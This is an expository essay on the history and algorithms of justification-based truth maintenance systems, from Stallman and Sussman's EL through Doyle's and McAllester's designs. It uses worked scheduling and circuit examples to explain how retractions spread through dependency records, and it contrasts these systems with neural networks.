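# Justification-based truth maintenance systems and the missing dependency records of neural networks

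## Why reasoning programs began to record their reasons

A truth maintenance system is the part of a reasoning program that records why the program accepts each conclusion. When someone withdraws a premise, the system uses this record to withdraw only the conclusions that depended on that premise. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) developed the idea in the 1970s. The simplest kind, the justification-based system, stores each conclusion with the statements that led to it.

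The underlying problem arises in everyday planning. Suppose the organiser of a village fair expects a marquee by noon because the driver said the van had left the depot at nine and the highways office said the coast road was open. She has therefore told the caterer to set up inside the marquee at one and asked four volunteers to come at midday. Then the highways office rings back to say that its report was about a different road and that it has no information about the coast road. The van still left at nine, but without the second report she no longer has grounds to expect the marquee by noon, although it may still arrive by then. She therefore has no grounds for the caterer's arrangement either. The volunteers should still come, because she also wants them to put out chairs, which doesn't depend on the road.

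To get this right, the organiser has two separate jobs. She has to know which conclusions depend on which reasons, such as that the noon arrival needs both reports and that the volunteers have a second reason to come. She also has to carry the withdrawal of the road report through to the arrival and then to the caterer, but stop at the volunteers. Computer scientists draw these dependencies as a dependency graph, with a point for each statement and arrows from reasons to the conclusions they support. The first job is to obtain the graph, and the second is to spread a change through it.

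The distinction matters because of a claim that researchers on reasoning programs largely solved the problem of spreading a retraction through a dependency graph, while for the neural networks that later came to dominate artificial intelligence, the hard part is getting a graph in the first place. A retraction here means withdrawing a premise, an assumption or a reason, and making the updates that follow. Either half of the claim could be wrong. Spreading a change might be slower, or leave more to arbitrary choice, than the village fair example suggests. A neural network's dependency graph might be hard to extract, or it might not exist.

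### Programs that only add

The problem first arose in symbolic AI, where programs manipulate sentence-like expressions according to explicit rules. The basic unit is the statement, an expression that is either true or false, such as "the van left at nine". An inference rule lets a program add a new statement when it already has certain others. Given "the van left at nine", "the coast road is open" and "a van that leaves at nine arrives by noon if the coast road is open", the program can add "the van arrives by noon". A premise is a statement that comes from outside the program rather than from inference. Shapiro (1998), in *Belief Revision and Truth Maintenance Systems*, points out that no such program can guarantee the truth of what it contains, so "belief" is a more accurate word than "knowledge". In this literature, a belief is a statement that the program currently accepts and reasons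 from.

Ordinary logic is monotonic, which means that if a statement A follows from a set of statements Φ, it also follows from every larger set that contains Φ. Adding an axiom to geometry, for example, never invalidates an existing proof. A program that reasons monotonically can keep its conclusions in one growing list. *The Organization of Expert Systems* (Stefik, Aikins and colleagues, 1982), a tutorial on programs that do the work of human specialists, starts with this design. The program adds each conclusion as it infers it, removes nothing, and can apply its rules in any order. The tutorial then explains that few real tasks allow this. Sensors give noisy readings, and patients change while a program is monitoring them. A diagnostician may begin by assuming that only one component is faulty, find halfway through that the assumption was unwarranted, and have to undo everything that followed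 from it.

A program that can only add statements cannot withdraw a conclusion when the facts behind it change. If it is told "the coast road is closed", it can add this to its list, but "the coast road is open" stays there too, along with the noon arrival inferred from it. In classical logic a contradiction implies every statement, so the list is now useless as a guide. Someone could remove the contradiction by deleting "the coast road is open" by hand, but the noon arrival would remain, and nothing on the list would show where it came from.

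A crude remedy is to throw away every conclusion, keep the remaining premises, and run all the rules again. This gives the correct result without any record of reasons. Part of the case for keeping a record is therefore that it saves computation, which it does not always do. In the textbook chapter *Introduction to Truth Maintenance Systems*, Forbus and de Kleer write that looking up stored inferences has to take less computation than repeating them. It usually doesn't when the rules take very little computation to run, and they advise against attaching a truth maintenance system to an interpreter for the logic programming language Prolog in most applications.

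### Undoing the latest choice first

The savings become large when a program has to guess. The problem solver (the part of the program that draws inferences) often lacks the information to settle a question, and can continue only by adopting an assumption, a belief it may have to give up later. If several assumptions together lead to a contradiction, at least one has to go. The traditional method, chronological backtracking, undoes the most recent choice that still has an untried alternative, and goes further back only when the alternatives at that point run out. The MIT programming language Micro-Planner made this form of search almost unavoidable. Doyle's 1976 proposal for a master's thesis at MIT, *The Use of Dependency Relationships in the Control of Reasoning*, reported that automatic backtracking had since fallen out of favour.

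A small count shows why. A program makes three choices, A, B and C, in that order, and each has ten possible values. The current value of A happens to conflict with every value of C, while B has nothing to do with the matter. The program sets A, sets B to its first value, and tries the ten values of C. All ten fail. The most recent choice with alternatives left is B, so the program moves B to its second value and tries the same ten values of C again, with the same result. Only when B has run out of values does the program change A, and by then it has tried

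10 values of B × 10 values of C = 100 combinations.

If the program records which choices produced each contradiction, its first ten records all list A and C, and none lists B. Changing B cannot help, so the program goes straight back to A after ten combinations, instead of the 100 it would try without records. Each further irrelevant choice between A and C, again with ten values, multiplies the number of combinations tried without records by ten but doesn't change the number tried with them. With three irrelevant choices, the program tries 10,000 combinations without records and 10 with them before returning to A.

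Shapiro makes the same point with a list of beliefs. A program accepts a hundred statements one after another, and the hundred-and-first produces a contradiction. Chronological backtracking withdraws the hundredth and tries again, then the ninety-ninth, and so on. If the third statement is at fault, the program needlessly withdraws 97 others before reaching it. Forbus and de Kleer describe two other kinds of waste. If a pair of choices led to a long computation, such as a finite element analysis, backtracking discards the results even though another branch of the search will need them. And a program that does not record which two choices contradicted each other will rediscover the contradiction in every branch that combines them.

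If the program chose C directly after A, the hundred trials would shrink to ten even without any records. Forbus and de Kleer say that programmers should reorder a search in this way whenever they can. But doing so requires knowing beforehand which choices interact, and people tend to want a program's help most with problems whose structure nobody understands well.

### EL and its justifications

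Analyzing electronic circuits was a problem of this sort. At the MIT Artificial Intelligence Laboratory in the mid-1970s, Richard Stallman and Gerald Jay Sussman wrote EL, a set of rules for working out the voltages and currents in a circuit. Other circuit programs relied on classical formal analysis. In *Heuristic Techniques in Computer Aided Circuit Analysis*, Sussman and Stallman wrote that EL instead used "inspection" methods, which also enabled it to explain its results. *Forward Reasoning and Dependency-Directed Backtracking in a System for Computer-Aided Circuit Analysis* (Stallman and Sussman, 1976), a laboratory memo that became a journal article in 1977, gives a fuller account. Stallman and Sussman wrote EL in ARS, a rule language. An ARS rule runs whenever facts matching its pattern appear in a shared database, and it adds its conclusions to that database, which may set off further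 rules.

In an example from Stefik and colleagues, a 10-volt supply feeds a ladder of resistors, and EL labels the unknown voltage at the far end *e*. By Ohm's law (current equals voltage divided by resistance), the last resistor, which is 5 ohms, carries a current of *e*/5. By Kirchhoff's current law, the current flowing into a point equals the current flowing out of it, so the neighbouring 5-ohm resistor also carries *e*/5. The voltage across that resistor is therefore *e* as well, and the voltage on the side nearer the supply is 2*e*. EL continues in this way until it reaches the supply, where the voltage is 8*e*. Since the supply gives 10 volts, 8*e* = 10 and *e* = 1.25 volts.

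Diodes and transistors require guesses, because the equations that describe them are too complicated for this step-by-step algebra. Engineers assume that the device is in one of a few states, each with a simple linear approximation, and then check whether the answer agrees with that assumption. EL did the same, with two states for a diode (on or off) and three for a transistor (active, cut off or saturated). A circuit with ten transistors therefore has 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations of states, and testing each one may take a lot of algebra.

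Stallman and Sussman's answer was to attach to every deduced fact a justification, which named the earlier facts used and the rule that had combined them. In the ladder, the justification for the voltage 2*e* would point to the voltage *e*, the current *e*/5, the resistance and Ohm's law. A user could read these justifications to see how EL had reached a result. The program itself used them to determine which facts it should currently accept. In the vocabulary that grew up around EL, a fact is *in* if a chain of justifications connects it, without going round in a circle, to assumptions now in force; otherwise it is *out*, which does not mean false. When EL changed its assumption about a transistor from active to cut off, everything that depended on the active state went out. Those facts stayed in the database, though, and could come back in if EL returned to the earlier assumption. (EL did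 have to redo some of the algebra after a change of assumption, and Stefik and colleagues mention special rules for deciding what to forget.)

EL also used the justifications to guide its search. When it found a contradiction, it traced the justifications back to the assumptions responsible, changed one of them, and stored the conflicting combination so as not to try it again. Later systems call a stored combination of this kind a nogood. Stallman and Sussman named the method dependency-directed backtracking. If a contradiction involves the states of just two transistors out of ten, remembering it eliminates 3⁸ = 6,561 of the 59,049 combinations. To find contradictions early, EL first ran the rules that detected them, then most of the electrical laws, and made new guesses only when nothing else remained to do.

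Tracing back from a contradiction identifies the assumptions that could have caused it, but not which one to withdraw. Stefik and colleagues observe that EL needed domain-specific knowledge to make that choice, and in 1982 they regarded the general question of how to choose among possible revisions as open.

The other difficulty concerned facts with more than one derivation. Doyle mentions programs by Richard Fikes and Drew McDermott that also recorded dependencies, but only one derivation of each fact at a time, which the ARS work showed was not enough. Suppose EL has derived a current from a voltage, and could equally derive the voltage from the current. If the original source of the voltage disappears, a program that doesn't check for circularity may use the current to support the voltage, leaving each fact supported only by the other. ARS therefore kept every derivation, and whenever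 a fact was withdrawn, it searched the entire database for non-circular support for each fact. Doyle thought this wasteful, since a change can affect only the facts that depend on it, and he proposed a more general system that would update just those.

The work at MIT extended beyond one program. In *Electrical Design*, Sussman (1977) argued that an engineer designs a circuit by repairing plans that are almost right, and that finding the faulty part requires an analysis that records the exact set of assumptions behind every result. In *AMORD*, de Kleer, Doyle, Rich, Steele and Sussman (1977) described a rule language with built-in recording of reasons. AMORD users could type WHY to see a fact's current justification, or EXPLAIN to see its complete proof.

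These researchers could record the dependency graph as their programs ran, instead of having to find it afterward. EL made each inference by running one rule on a handful of identifiable facts, so ARS only had to write down which facts the rule had used. Doyle remarks that the reasons recorded this way consist only of those facts and leave out the incidental timing of the program's steps. Recording the graph took little extra work, provided that the programmer built the recording in from the start. Stefik and colleagues wrote that every approach to revising beliefs depends critically on the dependency records that a program creates and saves.

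### Neural networks and language models

A neural network computes by arithmetic on long lists of numbers, and contains no list of statements or separate inference rules. The input, such as a picture or a sentence, enters as numbers and passes through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by other numbers, called parameters, adds up the products, and applies a simple operation such as replacing every negative result with zero. The parameters stay the same from one input to the next, and a large network has many billions of them. The intermediate results, called activations, change with every input. A training program sets the parameters, so no programmer chooses them one by one. It runs the network on an example, measures how far the output is from the desired one, and works out whether raising or lowering each parameter slightly would have reduced the error. It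 then shifts all the parameters a little in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this over an enormous number of examples. A language model is a neural network trained in this way to predict text. Given the beginning of a passage, it computes a probability for every word or fragment of a word that might come next. To write text, such as a chatbot's answer, the software around the model repeatedly picks one of these, adds it to the passage and runs the network again.

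## Doyle's truth maintenance system and how retraction spreads, 1978–1979

In 1976 Doyle proposed a program that would re-examine only the facts a change could affect, and he built it for his master's thesis at MIT. *Truth Maintenance Systems For Problem Solving* (Doyle, 1977) gave a one-page summary. The thesis appeared in January 1978, and an article, *A Truth Maintenance System*, followed in 1979. The summary describes a truth maintenance system as a notation for recording justifications combined with procedures for updating beliefs when new information comes in, which match the fair organiser's two jobs.

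EL had already done both jobs, but only for rules written in ARS. In *Truth Maintenance*, McAllester (1990) reviewed twelve years of work and concluded that Doyle's influential idea was that an independent module could maintain beliefs for many different reasoning programs, rather than any particular algorithm.

### The module and the problem solver

The problem solver does all the reasoning about the subject. It matches rules against statements, draws conclusions, selects assumptions, and determines how to respond to contradictions. For each statement it needs to track, it requests a node, a token representing that statement, from the truth maintenance system. Whenever it draws an inference, it sends the truth maintenance system a justification in terms of these nodes, and the truth maintenance system computes which nodes are in and which are out.

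The system has no access to what the nodes mean. "The marquee arrives by noon" might be node 14, which the system treats exactly like node 15. Doyle (1983), in *The Ins and Outs of Reason Maintenance*, wrote that the outside meanings of nodes have no bearing on how the system operates. The system therefore can't check whether an inference is good. If the problem solver reports that "the caterer owns a dog" suffices for "the marquee arrives by noon", the system records this and acts on it.

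The split also changes what it means for a statement to be in the database. The add-only programs believed every statement on the list. *Building Problem Solvers* (Forbus and de Kleer, 1993) separates mentioning a statement from believing it. Once the problem solver has mentioned a statement, the statement and its node stay in the database permanently, and the problem solver checks the node's status to find out whether the program currently believes the statement. Rules can also wait for a particular status, so that one rule runs when a node comes in and another when it goes out.

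### Justifications with two lists

Doyle's standard form of justification is the support-list justification, which he wrote as

(SL *inlist* *outlist*).

Each list contains nodes, and either may be empty. The justification is valid when every node on the inlist is in and every node on the outlist is out. A node may have several justifications, and one valid justification can be enough to bring it in, provided that the support does not run in a circle. (Doyle had another form, the conditional-proof justification, which he used mainly for dealing with contradictions.)

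This one form covers premises, ordinary deductions and assumptions. A premise has the justification (SL), which is always valid because both lists are empty. An ordinary deduction has nodes on its inlist and an empty outlist. For example, the inlist for the noon arrival would contain the two reports and the rule about the van. An assumption has at least one node on its outlist, so it depends on the program having no grounds for something else. In *A Glimpse of Truth Maintenance*, Doyle (1978) treats the two lists of an assumption as different kinds of reason. The inlist gives the grounds for making the assumption, and the outlist gives the specific gap in the program's knowledge that permits it.

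The outlist makes the system non-monotonic, so a new belief can invalidate an old one. Micro-Planner already had an operator that succeeded when an attempted proof failed. Doyle's outlist similarly let the system make an assumption when a proof was missing, but if the proof turned up later, the system withdrew the assumption and everything that depended on it.

Doyle's 1979 article illustrates this with an office program arranging a meeting. The program assumes the meeting is on Wednesday. It has a rule that, because of regular commitments, any Wednesday meeting must be at one o'clock. Later, another rule excludes Wednesday based on the day and time of a different engagement.

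| Node | Statement | Justification | Status at first | Status later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-1 | The meeting is on Wednesday | (SL (N-2)) | in | out |
| N-2 | The meeting is not on Wednesday | none at first; later, the rule and the other engagement | out | in |
| N-3 | The meeting is at one o'clock | (SL (N-1 and the rule about Wednesdays)) | in | out |

At first N-2 has no justification, so it is out. That makes the justification of N-1 valid, so N-1 is in, and it brings in N-3. When the problem solver supplies a justification for N-2, N-2 comes in and N-1 loses its support. N-1 and N-3 then both go out, without any instruction from the problem solver to delete them.

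The same device can choose among several possibilities. Suppose node G stands for "the meeting has to be on some weekday". The program can make Wednesday the default by giving it a justification with G on the inlist and the other four weekdays on the outlist. If Thursday later gets support of its own, Wednesday goes out. This only works if the programmer knows all the alternatives beforehand. When they turn up one at a time, Doyle lets Wednesday depend on "not Wednesday" being out, and has each alternative justify "not Wednesday". Adding Saturday then takes one more justification. But in this arrangement, if Wednesday has to go out because it leads to a contradiction, no other day automatically takes its place, and some outside procedure must set up a new default.

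### Out does not mean false

The meeting may be on Wednesday even when N-1 is out. To represent falsity, the program needs a separate node for the negation, as with N-1 and N-2. A statement P and its negation can each be in or out, which gives four states:

| | "not P" is in | "not P" is out |
|---|---|---|
| **P is in** | the program holds both, a contradiction | the program treats P as true |
| **P is out** | the program treats P as false | the program has no view |

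After the highways office withdrew its report, "the coast road is open" and "the coast road is closed" were both out, which put the organiser in the bottom right-hand state. A later call about a landslide would have moved her to the bottom left.

The top left-hand state is possible because the system doesn't treat the two nodes as opposites unless the problem solver declares a contradiction between them. In 1983 Doyle complained that readers had misunderstood this. He wrote that his system ensured that beliefs were acceptable given the justifications, but did not maintain their consistency in any important sense. By then he preferred to call such programs reason maintenance systems, "a less deceptive name".

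### Reasons that run in circles

"Acceptable given the justifications" has an exact meaning. Let M be the set of nodes that are in. M has to satisfy two conditions:

1. If every inlist node of a justification belongs to M and no outlist node does, then the node it justifies belongs to M as well.
2. The members of M can be put in an order *n*₁, *n*₂, …, *n*ₖ such that each one has a valid justification whose inlist contains only nodes earlier in the order.

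The second condition requires well-founded support. Its wording follows Beck (2017), in *Reviewing Justification-based Truth Maintenance Systems from a Logic Programming Perspective*; Doyle's own definition is equivalent for support-list justifications. The node *n*₁ has nothing before it, so its justification must have an empty inlist. Each later node's inlist can contain only earlier nodes, so no node can help support the nodes it depends on.

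Doyle's memo shows why the second condition is needed, using a circle like the one between EL's voltage and current. Let F stand for *x* + *y* = 4, G for *x* = 1 and H for *y* = 3. The program can derive H from F and G, and G from F and H. Suppose G originally has an outside source, and the program uses G to derive H. H then gains an outside source too, and the program records that G also follows from F and H. If both outside sources disappear, the remaining justifications still look valid as long as G and H are both in, because each supports the other. The set {F, G, H} satisfies the first condition but fails the second, since neither G nor H can come before the other. The only acceptable set is {F}. Such circles are common because an equation can usually be solved for any of its variables.

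Outlists also produce other kinds of circles. Suppose that F has the justification (SL () (G)) and G has (SL () (F)), so that each is believed in the absence of the other. Either {F} or {G} is then an acceptable set of beliefs, and the justifications give no reason to prefer one over the other. Doyle found that some ways of setting up alternatives create such circles.

A node F whose only justification is (SL (F)) can't consistently be in or out. If F is out, the justification is valid, so F should be in. If F is in, the justification is invalid, so F should be out. Doyle regarded such circles as bugs in the program using the system, and in his experience they came mostly from confusing in and out with true and false. For example, a programmer who wants to assume F "unless it's false" may write (SL (F)), thinking that out means false. The outlist should instead contain the node for "not F".

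The same trouble can be harder to spot. In the meeting example, the rule that excluded Wednesday used the day and time of the other engagement. Suppose it had also used N-3, on the grounds that the meeting would be at one o'clock and somebody was busy then. This is a natural way to write the rule, but it leaves no acceptable set. If N-1 is in, N-3 comes in, then N-2, which forces N-1 out. With N-1 out, N-3 and N-2 lose their support, and N-1 has to come back in. The remedy is to report the clash to the system as a contradiction, which triggers backtracking.

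### Updating after a change

Beck noted that Doyle had described his update procedure only informally, and rewrote its core as short, separate routines. The procedure needs a record of why each node is currently in or out. For a node that is in, the system stores one valid justification as its support. For a node that is out, it stores, for each justification, a node that makes that justification fail. While N-2 was in, for example, it was the reason N-1 was out. By following these links forward from a node, the system can find every other node whose status might change.

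Adding a justification then sets off these steps:

1. The system stores the justification. If the node it justifies is already in, nothing else needs to happen, and the new justification becomes a possible alternative support. If the node is out and the justification is invalid, the system notes which node makes it fail, and stops.
2. Otherwise, it collects the node and all the nodes whose present status rests on it, directly or through others.
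3. It unmarks the collected nodes, so that for the moment they are neither in nor out.
4. It looks for support from solid ground, meaning nodes whose status is settled. If an unmarked node has a justification that is valid on those nodes alone, it comes in. If every one of its justifications has already failed, it goes out. Each decision may settle others, so the system follows the consequences until it can decide nothing more.
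5. Any nodes still unmarked depend on one another. To break the circle, the system provisionally treats unmarked nodes as out and decides the rest on that basis. If it later has to bring in a node that it had been counting as out, it unmarks the nodes that relied on this and decides them again.
6. It checks whether any node that stands for a contradiction has come in, and if so, starts backtracking.
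7. It notifies the problem solver of the nodes whose status has changed.

An example from Beck, with five nodes a to e, needs all of the first five steps. Node a follows from either b or d. Node b holds if c is out. Node c follows from d, and also holds if e is out. Node d follows from c. At first e has no justification, so e is out and c is in. This brings in d and then a, and keeps b out. The problem solver now makes e a premise.

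The status of c depended on e being out, the statuses of b and d depended on c, and the status of a depended on d, so the system unmarks all four. Now that e is in, c has lost one of its two justifications. The other needs d, whose only justification needs c. The system cannot determine b until it has determined c, or a until it has determined b or d, so step 4 settles only e. In step 5 the system examines d and marks it out because its justification needs c, which is not in. That leaves c without support, so it goes out too. With c out, b comes in, and b brings in a. The final set is a, b and e. Both c and d are out, although each had a justification that named the other, and a is still in but is now supported by b instead of d.

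The order in which the system takes up the nodes doesn't change the result, because this example has only one acceptable set, but it does change the amount of work. If the system considers a straight after putting d out, it puts a out as well, since b is still unmarked, and then has to undo this when it brings in b. Beck shows that an unlucky implementation never stops, because after undoing its decisions about a and b, it takes up a first again and puts it out again. Shuffling the order at random gets it out of the loop. It also helps to go back to step 4 after each provisional decision. Neither remedy works when there is no acceptable set, and the procedure may then run forever or even bring in a node that supports itself.

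In 1983 Doyle was himself dissatisfied with how his program chose when several sets were acceptable. Ideally the new set would differ from the old one as little as possible. He didn't know whether a program could achieve this efficiently, and his own only approximated it, so that it sometimes changed more beliefs than necessary. All of these difficulties come from outlists. (Later theory showed that even finding out whether an acceptable set exists is hard in general once justifications have them.)

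Removing a justification is a different operation from adding one, and Beck found no explicit procedure for it in Doyle's description. The problem solver can work around this by putting an extra node on the outlist of any justification it may later withdraw, then making that node a premise to withdraw it. But a premise is permanent, so the problem solver can restore the justification only by adding a new copy with another extra node, and the record keeps growing. Beck's own version removes the justification outright. If the node it justified was already out, or had a different supporting justification, nothing more needs to happen. Otherwise the system collects the affected nodes and updates them as before.

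### Retraction in two passes

The procedure is simpler if justifications have no outlists, and Forbus and de Kleer teach this version. They call systems with outlists surprisingly hard to use and of limited utility. McAllester also restricted his survey to systems without outlists, partly because most practical applications did not use them.

In the textbook version, a justification is a plain implication from a set of nodes to another node. Justifications and premises are permanent, but the problem solver can switch certain nodes, called assumptions, on or off. The system must keep a node "in" exactly when it follows logically from the justifications and the assumptions that are switched on. Exactly one set of nodes always meets this condition, regardless of the order in which the problem solver supplied the justifications.

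To switch an assumption on, the system brings in its node, then any nodes whose justifications have become valid as a result, and continues from there. This process has to end because it only brings nodes in. Each node that comes in by inference records one supporting justification, even if it has several valid ones. Following these supports back from any node never leads in a circle.

Switching an assumption off is harder. Suppose that A, B, C and D are assumptions, all switched on, and that the problem solver has reported five justifications:

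- A and B together give E.
- C gives E.
- D and E together give F.
- F gives G.
- G gives F.

E's supporting justification is the one from A and B, F's is the one from D and E, and G's is the one from F. The justifications from C to E and from G to F are also valid, but neither is currently a supporting justification.

The problem solver now retracts A. In the first pass, the system marks A out, along with every node whose support traces back to it. E's support used A, F's used E, and G's used F, so all three go out. In the second pass, the system looks for other support for the nodes it has just marked out. C is still in and supports E, so E comes back in. With D and E both in, F comes back in, which brings G back in too. When the process ends, only A has changed status.

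Next the problem solver retracts C. E's support is now the justification from C, so the first pass marks C, E, F and G as out. In the second pass, E has no valid justification because A and C are both out. F needs either E or G, and G needs F, so all three stay out.

| Node | At first | A retracted, first pass | A retracted, second pass | C retracted, first pass | C retracted, second pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
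| A | in | out | out | out | out |
| B | in | in | in | in | in |
| C | in | in | in | out | out |
| D | in | in | in | in | in |
| E | in, from A and B | out | in, from C | out | out |
| F | in, from D and E | out | in, from D and E | out | out |
| G | in, from F | out | in, from F | out | out |

Forbus and de Kleer warn of a strong temptation to merge the two passes by looking for alternative support as soon as a node loses its support. In this graph, the merged version handles the retraction of A correctly. When C goes out as well, E goes out, as it should, and F loses its support. But G is still in, so the program finds that G gives F and keeps F in. G therefore never loses its support, and F and G would stay in for good, each supporting the other with no assumption beneath them. Northwestern University's lecture slides *Truth Maintenance Systems* (2008) work through the same mistake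 on a similar graph. The two-pass version avoids it because every node that might have depended on C is already out when the search for alternatives begins, and so can't serve as a reason.

If the problem solver later switches C on again, E, F and G come back in, and no rules need to be rerun because the justifications are still in the database.

### The cost of a retraction

Rerunning all the rules from the remaining premises would also give the right result. *Implementing Retraction*, a University of Texas at Austin teaching page, calls this inefficient because a retraction is likely to have only limited effects.

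The two-pass method's work grows in proportion to the part of the graph it touches. In one retraction, each node goes out at most once and comes back at most once, and the system looks only at justifications connected to those nodes. According to McAllester, spreading beliefs through a set of such justifications takes time linear in its total size. This depends on how the program checks them. If it goes through the whole inlist each time a node comes in, a justification with 100 inlist nodes could need up to 100 × 100 = 10,000 checks. Forbus and de Kleer suggest, as an exercise, keeping a count of missing nodes with each justification instead. The program can then subtract one as each node comes in, 100 times altogether, and act when the count reaches zero.

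The method can process a much larger part of the graph than it ends up changing. Retracting A made E, F and G go out and then come back in. If 10,000 further conclusions had rested on G, they would have gone out and come back in too. The amount of this extra work depends partly on chance. If the problem solver had reported the justification from C before the one from A and B, E might have had C as its support from the start, and retracting A would then have affected only A.

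Other designs divide up the work differently. McAllester describes one that keeps the assumptions in a stack, each with a list of the beliefs it added. The program can remove the top assumption very quickly by undoing its list, but to remove one further down, it has to take off every assumption above it and then put those back. Forbus and de Kleer mention a lazy design that stores no statuses and works out a node's status only when the problem solver queries it. This would be better if retractions were frequent and queries rare, but in most programs queries greatly outnumber retractions.

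The first half of the claim about retraction is well supported for justifications without outlists. There is one right answer, and a short algorithm finds it in time that grows at most in proportion to the size of the record. Doyle's original system could express more, but its justifications left some choices open and its updates might not end. Both kinds of system start from a complete list of justifications supplied by the problem solver.

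### Belief without independent existence

In the 1979 article, Doyle generalized from his design to argue that all a thinker really has at any moment is a current set of reasons. He held that beliefs, desires and other attitudes arise from those reasons and have no independent existence.

As a description of his program, this is nearly literal. The lazy design makes it easiest to see, since the program stores justifications and a list of assumptions, and contains no beliefs at all until somebody asks a question. Storing the status of every node saves time without changing the answers. If someone erased all the statuses, the system could work them out again from the record, whereas nobody could reconstruct the justifications from the statuses. (With outlists the record may allow several acceptable sets, and then the program's history and the order of its steps decide between them. Even so,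 the program can hold no belief that the record does not support.)

The record therefore determines what the program believes, so changing the record and running the update is enough to change a belief. The truth maintenance system has no second copy of "the marquee arrives by noon" that could remain after its reasons are gone. When a user asks why a node is in, the system shows the justification that is keeping it in, not a plausible explanation made up afterwards.

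The problem solver can leave out part of a justification. Suppose it concludes from both the driver's message and the road report that the marquee will arrive by noon, but lists only the driver's message. When the highways office withdraws its report, the truth maintenance system keeps the noon arrival in, which is correct given the incomplete record.

Doyle remarked that people do not always work like this, since their beliefs can outlast the reasons for them. Years later, the fair organiser may still be sure that vans from that depot are never late, but have forgotten what persuaded her. If she then learned that the driver had been lying to her all along, she could not tell whether she ought to give up this belief.

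## Contradictions and sets of assumptions, 1979–1986

In the examples so far, somebody told the program which belief to withdraw, but a contradiction alone doesn't show which one to withdraw. EL had used dependency-directed backtracking to trace each contradiction to the guesses behind it, and Doyle built a more general form of this method into his truth maintenance system. David McAllester at MIT and Johan de Kleer at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center then designed systems that handled contradictions differently.

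### Doyle's four steps

Backtracking starts when a node that the problem solver has declared a contradiction comes in. Only assumptions, the nodes whose current support relies on an outlist, are candidates for withdrawal. Doyle's 1979 article sets out four steps:

1. Find the maximal assumptions. The system follows the supporting justifications back from the contradiction and collects the assumptions it reaches. It leaves out any assumption that supports another one in the collection, so a guess that rests on an earlier guess comes up for withdrawal first.
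2. Record the nogood. The system creates a node which states that the collected assumptions cannot all hold together.
3. Choose a culprit and justify its denial. The system picks one of the assumptions, then picks a node from the outlist that the culprit depends on. It gives that node a new justification, with the nogood and the remaining assumptions on the inlist. (If the culprit's outlist had other nodes, they go on the outlist of the new justification.) The chosen node comes in, so the culprit goes out.
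4. Repeat if needed. The contradiction may still be in because of some other chain of reasons, in which case the system starts again. If it finds no assumptions beneath the contradiction, it reports to the problem solver that it cannot resolve the matter.

The third step is a small proof by contradiction. If two assumptions cannot both hold and one of them does, the other does not.

The nogood needs an unusual kind of support because an ordinary justification, with the contradiction on its inlist, would create one of the circles that leave no acceptable set of beliefs. Once the culprit went out, the contradiction would go out, and the nogood with it. The culprit's denial would then lose its justification, so the culprit would come back in and the contradiction would return.

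Doyle's conditional-proof justification avoids the circle. He wrote it as

(CP *consequent* *inhypotheses* *outhypotheses*),

and it is valid if the consequent would be in whenever all the inhypotheses were in and all the outhypotheses were out. Logicians reason in the same way when they assume A, prove B from it, and conclude "if A then B", which does not depend on A being true. The nogood has the contradiction as its consequent and the collected assumptions as its inhypotheses, so it stays in after one of those assumptions has gone. The system can easily check such a justification only while the hypotheses actually hold. When they do, it works out which other beliefs the contradiction rested on, and stores an ordinary support-list justification made up of those.

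### A meeting at ten

Doyle's example is a program that tries to schedule a meeting for ten o'clock in either room 813 or room 801. It assumes that the time is ten o'clock unless "not ten" is in, and that the room is 813 unless "801" is in. At first, the meeting is at ten in room 813.

Room 813 now turns out to be already booked at ten. The problem solver creates a node, "clash", justifies it with "ten" and "813", and declares it a contradiction. Both nodes are maximal assumptions, so the system creates nogood 1, which rules out the pair. The clash depends only on those two assumptions, so the conditional proof supporting nogood 1 amounts to a premise. The system picks "813" as the culprit. The only node on its outlist is "801", which receives the justification (SL (nogood 1, ten)). "801" comes in, and "813" and the clash go out, so the meeting is at ten in room 801.

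Another rule then finds that room 801 is unavailable, and the problem solver declares a second contradiction, which depends on "801". That node is no longer an assumption, because its new justification has an empty outlist. The justification depends on nogood 1 and "ten", so "ten" is the only assumption the system finds. The system records nogood 2, which contains only "ten", and uses it to justify "not ten".

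| Node | At first | After the first contradiction | After the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| ten | in | in | out |
| not ten | out | out | in |
| 813 | in | out | in |
| 801 | out | in | out |
| nogood 1 (ten and 813) | – | in | in |
| nogood 2 (ten) | – | – | in |

When "ten" goes out, "801" loses its support, which allows "813" to come back in. The meeting is in room 813 at some time other than ten, and the problem solver has to propose the time. Because the system had recorded why room 801 was chosen, it identified, without outside help, the problem with that room as a reason to change the time.

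Doyle's program picked both the culprit and the denial at random. If it had picked "ten" first, the meeting would have stayed in room 813 and the trouble with room 801 would not have mattered, so here the random choice only added an extra round. But if room 801 had been free, the choice would have settled whether the meeting took place at ten in room 801 or at another hour in room 813. The better option might depend on who can attend at eleven or which room has a projector, and the dependency graph contains neither fact. Doyle called this blind search and considered it inadequate for all but the simplest problems.

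The claim that retraction was largely solved therefore covers carrying out a withdrawal, but not choosing what to withdraw.

### McAllester's clauses

Doyle's system treats "ten" and "not ten" as separate nodes and relies on the problem solver to connect them. McAllester's *A Three Valued Truth Maintenance System* (1978) instead uses one node for both a statement and its negation, with the value true, false or unknown. In *An Outlook on Truth Maintenance* (1980), McAllester gave the truth maintenance system all of the propositional deduction, which is reasoning about whole statements joined by "and", "or", "not" and "if". The problem solver only had to decide which particular cases of its general rules to pass to the truth maintenance system. Designs of this kind became known as logic-based truth maintenance systems.

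In place of one-way justifications, the system stores clauses. A clause is a list of alternatives, at least one of which must hold. An example from the University of Washington's *LTMS*, a lecture slide, is "it is not raining, or I have no umbrella, or I am dry". This one clause supports inferences in three directions:

- If it is raining and I have an umbrella, I am dry.
- If it is raining and I am not dry, I have no umbrella.
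- If I have an umbrella and am not dry, it is not raining.

A justification-based system would need three justifications to do the same, and six nodes instead of three.

McAllester's *Reasoning Utility Package User's Manual, Version One*, a guide to the software he had written by 1982, describes how the deductions work. For each clause, the system counts the alternatives that are not yet false. The count for the umbrella clause starts at three. It falls to two when "it is raining" is set to true, and to one when "I am dry" is set to false. The last alternative must now hold, so the system sets "I have an umbrella" to false and records the clause as the reason. This method is called unit propagation. If a count reaches zero, every alternative is false and the system has a contradiction. Retraction uses the same two passes as in the justification-based system.

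Handling contradictions is simpler than in Doyle's system. The earlier booking becomes the clause "not ten, or not 813". If both statements are premises, the count is zero. Once the system retracts "813", the count rises to one, and unit propagation sets "813" to false because "ten" is true. The clause serves as the nogood and needs no conditional proof, because clauses are permanent and do not depend on any assumption.

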